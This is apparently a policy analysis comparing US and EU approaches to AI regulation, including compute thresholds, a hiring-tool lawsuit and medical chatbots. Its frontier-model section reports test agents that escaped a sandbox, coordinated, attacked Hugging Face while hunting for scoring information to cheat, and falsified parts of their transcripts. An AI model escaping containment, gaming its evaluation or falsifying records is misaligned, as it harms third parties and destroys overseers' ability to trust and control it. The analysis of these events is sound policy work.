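| High-risk AI in regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |
| Transparency duties | Apply since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| General-purpose models | Duties apply since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
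| Everything else | No specific duties | None |

Large companies face the higher figure. For most breaches, small and medium-sized companies face the lower one, as Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) explains. Providers of general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

High-risk duties for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026 but were postponed to December 2027. According to the amending law, technical standards were not ready and governments had not set up their national authorities in time. The law also confirms an exemption for existing products. If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before December 2027, it can keep selling that system under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. A company with a nearly finished hiring tool therefore has a good reason to launch it before then. Systems intended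 for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

The EU AI Act began as a plan for regulating AI by how it is used, yet its rules for general-purpose models are now in force, while its main rules for AI in hiring, credit and education are not.

### How close the Act is to MIT's plan

Like MIT's plan, the Act makes most duties depend on intended purpose, and it leaves much of the work to existing authorities. The AI Office has exclusive power over AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, except where the amending law leaves them to national regulators. These exceptions include AI in products that already have their own safety laws, in critical infrastructure and in courts, as well as certain systems run by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

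MIT would base the duties for AI systems on each field's existing law, whereas the EU wrote one set of requirements for all high-risk AI and added it to those laws. The Commission argues that existing law gives some protection but cannot address the problems specific to AI. For instance, it may be impossible to find out why a system rejected someone, and therefore whether the rejection was unfair.

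That argument is good for hiring or public benefits, where the victim may never learn enough to complain, but weaker for products that inspectors already test. Ebers criticizes the Act for doubling companies' regulatory burdens and giving several enforcers overlapping jobs. The MIT group feared roughly the same problems when it objected to starting afresh.

EU lawmakers have since moved somewhat closer to MIT's position. The 2026 amendments take machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and put equivalent AI requirements into the existing machinery law, which the text describes as a move "to a sectoral approach". By August 2027, the Commission must also identify where other product laws already give equal protection, so that it can limit the Act's duties there. The common standard remains, though, and sector regulators have to match it.

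### Executive Order 14110

Biden's order also combined existing agencies with special treatment for powerful models, but he had to act without new legislation. A principle in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) is close to MIT's equivalence rule: using AI "does not excuse organizations from their legal obligations".

Most of the order gives federal agencies tasks with deadlines. The Treasury had 150 days to report on how banks should manage AI-related cybersecurity risks. Homeland Security had 180 days to work NIST's AI risk guidance into its safety guidelines for critical infrastructure. NIST had 270 days to write a companion to that guidance for generative AI, as did the Department of Energy to plan tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The order only "encouraged" independent regulators, such as the SEC, to take part,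 because its definition of an agency excluded them.

The order's binding demand on AI companies was a reporting requirement under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Biden told the Commerce Department to use the law to collect information on "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk, for example by making it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon. Until Commerce wrote a technical definition, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters.

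Biden's order required developers to report their training plans, how they protected the finished model, and the results of safety tests, but no test result would have stopped a release. In practice, this was an unusually detailed form of registration, and the order did not create a license or a new regulator.

Agencies did much of what Biden asked. Commerce was demanding reports from developers by the end of January 2024, the Treasury published its report in March, and NIST published its generative AI companion in July. Commerce also set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST. In September, it proposed a permanent rule that would have made developers report every quarter, but had not finished it when Biden left office.

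President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, as item (ggg) in a long list of canceled orders (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). Days later, he ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025). The reporting duty ended, but NIST's guidance remained because it was voluntary and NIST did not need Biden's order to publish it. The AI Safety Institute continues as CAISI, with a different emphasis.

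An executive order can start work quickly, but it can use only powers Congress has already granted, and the next president can revoke it. The parts of Biden's order that lasted were those an agency could continue under its own mandate. This supports MIT's case for relying on existing agencies, but only for guidance and expertise. The one duty that bound frontier developers depended on the order and lasted less than fifteen months.

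Lawmakers can also delay a statute, as the EU did with the AI Act's high-risk duties, but changing a statute takes longer than cancelling an executive order and happens in public. The Commission proposed its amendments in November 2025, Parliament and the Council both had to agree, and the final version took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. Companies had eight months' warning, and the duties are still due to begin later. Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary model reviews is as easy to cancel as Biden's order was.

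### Why both used training compute

The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one, and a rough calculation shows which models fall between them. For a standard language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it is trained on. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. In models that use only some of their parameters at a time, only the active ones count.

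A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below both thresholds. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens uses:

6 × (500 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations is above the EU threshold of 10^25 but below the American threshold of 10^26. Its developer would have had to notify the European Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties, but would not have had to report to the US government under the 10^26 test. The model would have needed more than 33 trillion training tokens to cross the American threshold.

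The formula covers only the main training run. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the EU total also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. If the smaller model's developer used another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP on those, the model would reach the EU threshold too. Another company that modifies the larger model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, here more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Very few companies that adapt someone else's model will use nearly that much.

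Training compute is a rough, indirect measure of a model's danger. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) finds that compute also correlates with risk, though imperfectly. But as algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so a fixed threshold misses more dangerous models. Specialized models can be dangerous with much less compute, which is why Biden's order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. Danger also depends on who can use a model, with what tools and under what safeguards, and the FLOP count doesn't reflect any of these.

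Lawmakers used compute anyway because developers can estimate it before training starts, while a model's full abilities may, according to the recital, become clear only after its release. A high threshold also exempts most developers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) accepts using compute to sort models but argues that it should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. That seems right, and both governments mostly took this approach. Models above the threshold received closer attention, but neither government made crossing it a ground for refusing release.

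The Act requires the Commission to update its training-compute threshold when technology makes that necessary, but the version of the law in the European Commission's *Article 51*, current to July 2026, still sets it at 10^25 floating-point operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26, which would ease the burden on developers of models that are no longer near the frontier. It also points out that regulators have no independent technical way to check the compute a company reports. Nor can they detect whether a company has stayed under the threshold by splitting up its training or by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output. The AI Office can demand documents and fine a company for false ones, but it first has to suspect that the reported figure is wrong.

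## A hiring tool, a medical chatbot and a frontier model under each approach

A program that ranks job applicants, a chatbot that people ask about their symptoms, and a model that can break into computer systems pose different problems for a regulator. Applying the MIT framework, the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, the EU AI Act and Biden's order to each one shows who would be responsible for it, and when. The comparison is a poor guide to how well a scheme would work in practice. Congress never enacted the MIT or Blumenthal–Hawley plans, so only their text can be assessed. Most of the real examples come from lawsuits, which involve claims that are still unproven and leave out hiring tools that treat people fairly.

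### The hiring tool

Suppose a company builds a tool on a general-purpose model, as in MIT's example of an AI stack, and sells it to employers to rank job applicants. Under the MIT framework, the tool's intended purpose would put it under the EEOC and the laws that agency already enforces, including Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. These laws forbid deliberate discrimination. They can also forbid a practice with a "disparate impact", which looks neutral but rejects one group much more often than another without a good enough business reason. Disparate-impact claims suit software well because the applicant doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

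The EEOC has largely stepped back from this role. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC backed a job applicant's lawsuit against the software company Workday, citing AI guidance that the agency later deleted. On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* predicted few or no new federal cases of this kind, and more from state agencies and private plaintiffs. The statutes have not changed, but the agency that MIT would put in charge of hiring tools is under orders not to use disparate impact, the part of the law that best fits those tools.

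Private lawsuits remain, and the most important one to follow is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley says that companies using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 positions. He sued Workday rather than the employers, and in 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as their agent. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) let Mobley invite other applicants to join his age discrimination claim, treating Workday's recommendation system as a single policy that affected them all.

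In March 2026, Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law, though two federal appeals courts have held that they can't. HR Dive (2026) reported that Workday had relied on *Loper Bright*, the decision that ended Chevron deference. Lin answered that judges may still give weight to an agency's reading of a statute if they find it persuasive, and the EEOC's long-standing view persuaded her. The agency's old interpretation therefore helped preserve a kind of claim that the agency may no longer pursue. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal the ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

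More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says recruiters at each employer choose whom to reject. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison could hurt the plaintiffs if it holds up, but it rests on their recollections rather than hiring records. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, about four years after Mobley sued.

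MIT's rule for AI stacks would make Workday's "software vendor" defense harder to sustain, since it gives primary responsibility to whoever provides and uses the finished tool. Two companies built Workday's features, and each customer decides which to switch on and how to set them up, so without a clear rule everyone involved can blame someone else.

Workday's other main argument is that, for the overwhelming majority of those who joined, "there is no evidence" that its AI scored them. Applicants have almost no way to find out whether it did. The notice and human review that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed would help. Their license would cover the underlying general-purpose model if it were sophisticated enough. The ranking tool would need its own license if hiring counted as a high-risk situation, but they did not settle whether it does.

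The EU AI Act does settle this. It lists hiring as high-risk, so from December 2027 the provider would have to keep logs that a national authority could ask to see. Biden's order did the least for applicants. It gave the Labor Department a year to write guidance for federal contractors on using AI in hiring, and left other employers subject to existing law.

Existing law already covers the harm from the hiring tool, but applicants lack the evidence to use it and a federal agency willing to help them. Notice and logs would fix more of these problems than licensing the underlying model, because a ranking's fairness depends heavily on the finished tool and the employer's settings.

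### The medical chatbot

Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can regulate software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises doctors, if the doctor can check the basis for each recommendation. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026 and became more lenient, for instance toward software that gives a doctor a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly.

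A chatbot sold to the public as a way to diagnose rashes would therefore be a device, and the FDA could keep it off the market until its maker showed that it worked. Over many years, the agency has authorized well over a thousand devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images.

A general chatbot is much harder to classify. The FDA can infer what use a maker intends from how it designs, advertises and sells the product. But under a 2021 rule, a company's knowledge that customers use its product in a certain way is not enough on its own to show that the company intends that use. A provider that knows millions of people ask its chatbot about their symptoms therefore has a fair chance of staying outside the FDA's rules if it says the product is not for diagnosis. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that can draw on a user's medical records,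 and said it was not meant for diagnosis or treatment.

There are reasons to be wary of closing this gap by classifying every chatbot as a medical device. People also ask search engines about their symptoms, and a full FDA review of each new model could take longer than the model stays current. Huttenlocher and colleagues propose a more modest approach in their rules for general-purpose systems. A provider that said its chatbot was not meant for medical advice would need guardrails against that use, and could face heavier liability for harm it should have foreseen. A disclaimer would therefore add to the provider's duties, whereas under the FDA's rules it mostly removes them. A legislature or court would first have to adopt the idea.

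By November 2026, attorneys general in at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, and their complaints included dangerous medical advice, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The earliest of these suits, announced in the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accuses the company of deceptive practices, including hiding serious risks while marketing the product aggressively. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. States can bring deception claims without settling whether a chatbot is a medical device, but these claims come after people say they have been harmed, and they do not set a standard for how accurate medical advice must be.

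None of the other schemes sets such a standard for a general chatbot either. Blumenthal and Hawley would require a license for a model like GPT-4, but the license conditions concern how the developer manages risk and need not include checking the quality of the model's medical answers. They would also let injured users sue without Section 230 blocking the claim. The EU requires the provider to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Its high-risk rules would apply if the chatbot were a medical device that needed an outside assessment, but whether it counts as a device under EU law also depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose, so a disclaimer helps the provider there too. A clinic that turns the chatbot into a diagnostic device can become responsible for the provider's duties. Biden ordered the health department to set up a program for tracking clinical errors caused by AI in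 health-care settings, but it would not have covered someone asking a chatbot for advice at home.

### The frontier model

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but about 1,200 agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, found a way to communicate with one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI initially said the models were looking for the test's answers at Hugging Face. METR concluded that they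 were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored.

METR's investigation had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove non-public information from the report. They also relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise, and METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. The broad account seems solid. But in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, the agents had falsified parts of the record, though only on a small scale, which should worry anyone who plans to rely on audits.

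All this happened during testing, and one of the models was still unreleased, so a check that applied only at public release would have come too late. OpenAI's monitoring was also late. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. California's law on frontier models, in force since January, gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state. But it covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running.

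Under the MIT framework, a model in testing has no stated purpose and so no regulator. Huttenlocher and colleagues allow for a narrow agency that might oversee it, but they would not give that agency the power to stop a test.

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework works better for the frontier model than for the hiring tool or the medical chatbot. It would license developers based on how they run their companies, so a company already licensed for an earlier model would have had to manage risks and report harmful incidents while testing the next one. The oversight body could presumably have withdrawn the license afterward. This is a generous reading, because the one-page outline doesn't specify whether its duties cover internal tests. The framework also requires testing before deployment, but the problem at OpenAI came from a hacking test. A licensing law that requires more tests of dangerous abilities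 will also need rules for running them safely.

The EU AI Act imposes duties on developers of systemic-risk models, but it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is doubtful that those duties cover an unreleased model. The Commission also could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August, about three weeks after the attack. Under Biden's order, the Commerce Department would have received some information about a model above the order's compute threshold, including test results, but President Trump had revoked the order eighteen months earlier, and it could not have stopped the test anyway.

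| | MIT framework | Blumenthal–Hawley | EU AI Act | Biden's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hiring tool** | EEOC and courts, mostly after harm; applicants may not know AI ranked them | License for the underlying model, perhaps for the tool; notice and human review | National authorities from December 2027; provider mostly checks itself | Guidance for federal contractors |
| **Medical chatbot** | FDA before sale if the maker intends a medical use; otherwise mainly liability | License for the model; no standard for medical advice | Disclosure now; high-risk duties later, and only for some medical devices | Tracking of errors in health-care settings |
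| **Frontier model in testing** | No regulator; courts after harm | Oversight body, if the license covers internal tests | AI Office, but weak hold before a model reaches the market | Reports to Commerce; no power to stop a test |

### California's suit against OpenAI

With no regulator clearly in charge, state attorneys general acted themselves. A group of them wrote to OpenAI on 4 August (Iowa Attorney General, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026), and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena later that month. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November.

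California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community. Both laws long predate concern about AI agents, so the suit applies existing law to AI, as the MIT group proposes. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. MIT's toaster test similarly depends on what the provider could have foreseen, and neither the test nor Bonta's argument requires that a model be able to intend anything. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that it has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Boone, OpenAI replied that the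 suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

The liability half of MIT's plan is hard to apply to this case. The toaster test divides responsibility between a product's provider and its user, but here there was no user and, for the unreleased model, no product. Besides payment, Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. If he wins, the court may have to decide how securely a company must contain its models, a job that regulators normally do with specialist staff. Calculating the profit from a test of an unreleased model will also be hard.

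The suit has already shown that liability is slow. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and California sued four months later. Liability can also leave the state short of information. The complaint says that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages, while METR, which OpenAI had invited, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. If California's account is right, METR learned far more than a state with legal powers, and OpenAI can choose not to invite anyone next time. An agency with a right to inspect, of the kind that licensing would create, would be in a better position than either.

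### The FDA as a model

Several people, including Gary Marcus at the 2023 Senate hearing, have suggested treating AI the way the FDA treats drugs. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies' power, examined the idea in detail and attributed the FDA's strength to its control over market entry, since a company can't make money from a drug it can't market. Fines are a much weaker threat, because the largest technology companies can treat them as a cost of doing business. The FDA can also ban people from the industry for illegal conduct and block imports.

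Requiring approval before sale would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but the FDA's control over drugs begins well before sale. A company generally needs the agency's clearance before it gives an experimental drug to people, because the trial itself can hurt them. This earlier control seems a more useful precedent for AI than approval before sale. The equivalent would be a review of a developer's containment plan before it tests a model's hacking abilities with the safeguards off.

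An earlier check makes it harder to decide which companies the law should cover. The AI Now Institute points out that if the market includes every company that develops AI for its own use, Walmart is an AI company. A threshold based on training compute would cover fewer companies, but the institute distrusts Biden's threshold, which was just above the largest model in use at the time, and argues that risk depends on where people use a system. That objection is good for the hiring tool and the chatbot but weaker for a model that can break into other companies' computers, because that ability is dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it.

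The institute expects that Congress would also need to define a new agency's jurisdiction, and then either move some work out of existing agencies or make them cooperate with it. This should be fairly simple for the hacking model, because no existing agency approves such tests. The EEOC could keep the hiring tool, with technical help. A dispute seems most likely over the chatbot, because the new agency would have approved the model while the FDA remained responsible for medical devices, and each could leave checking the medical advice to the other. The institute suggests letting agencies exchange confidential information, which would at least allow the FDA to see the results of the new agency's tests.

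Approval can weaken liability, too. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's full premarket approval of a medical device blocks many state-law claims about its safety. An AI law modeled on the FDA could give developers the same protection unless Congress ruled it out. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework rules it out by keeping developers open to lawsuits.

The institute advises spelling out the agency's powers in the statute, including the power to interpret ambiguous terms. Besides *Loper Bright*, it cites the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. The doctrine would favor a new law over reliance on existing agencies if, say, the FDA tried to regulate every general-purpose chatbot under its current statute.

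An AI agency should be more cautious about copying the FDA's funding than any other part of its example. Fees from the companies that apply to the FDA pay for 65% of its work, according to a 2022 estimate that the institute cites. The agency negotiates these fees with the industry every five years and has to report back on how it spent the money and whether it met its deadlines. The FDA collects fees from many companies, but an agency for frontier models would have only about five to charge, so it could hardly afford to lose one.
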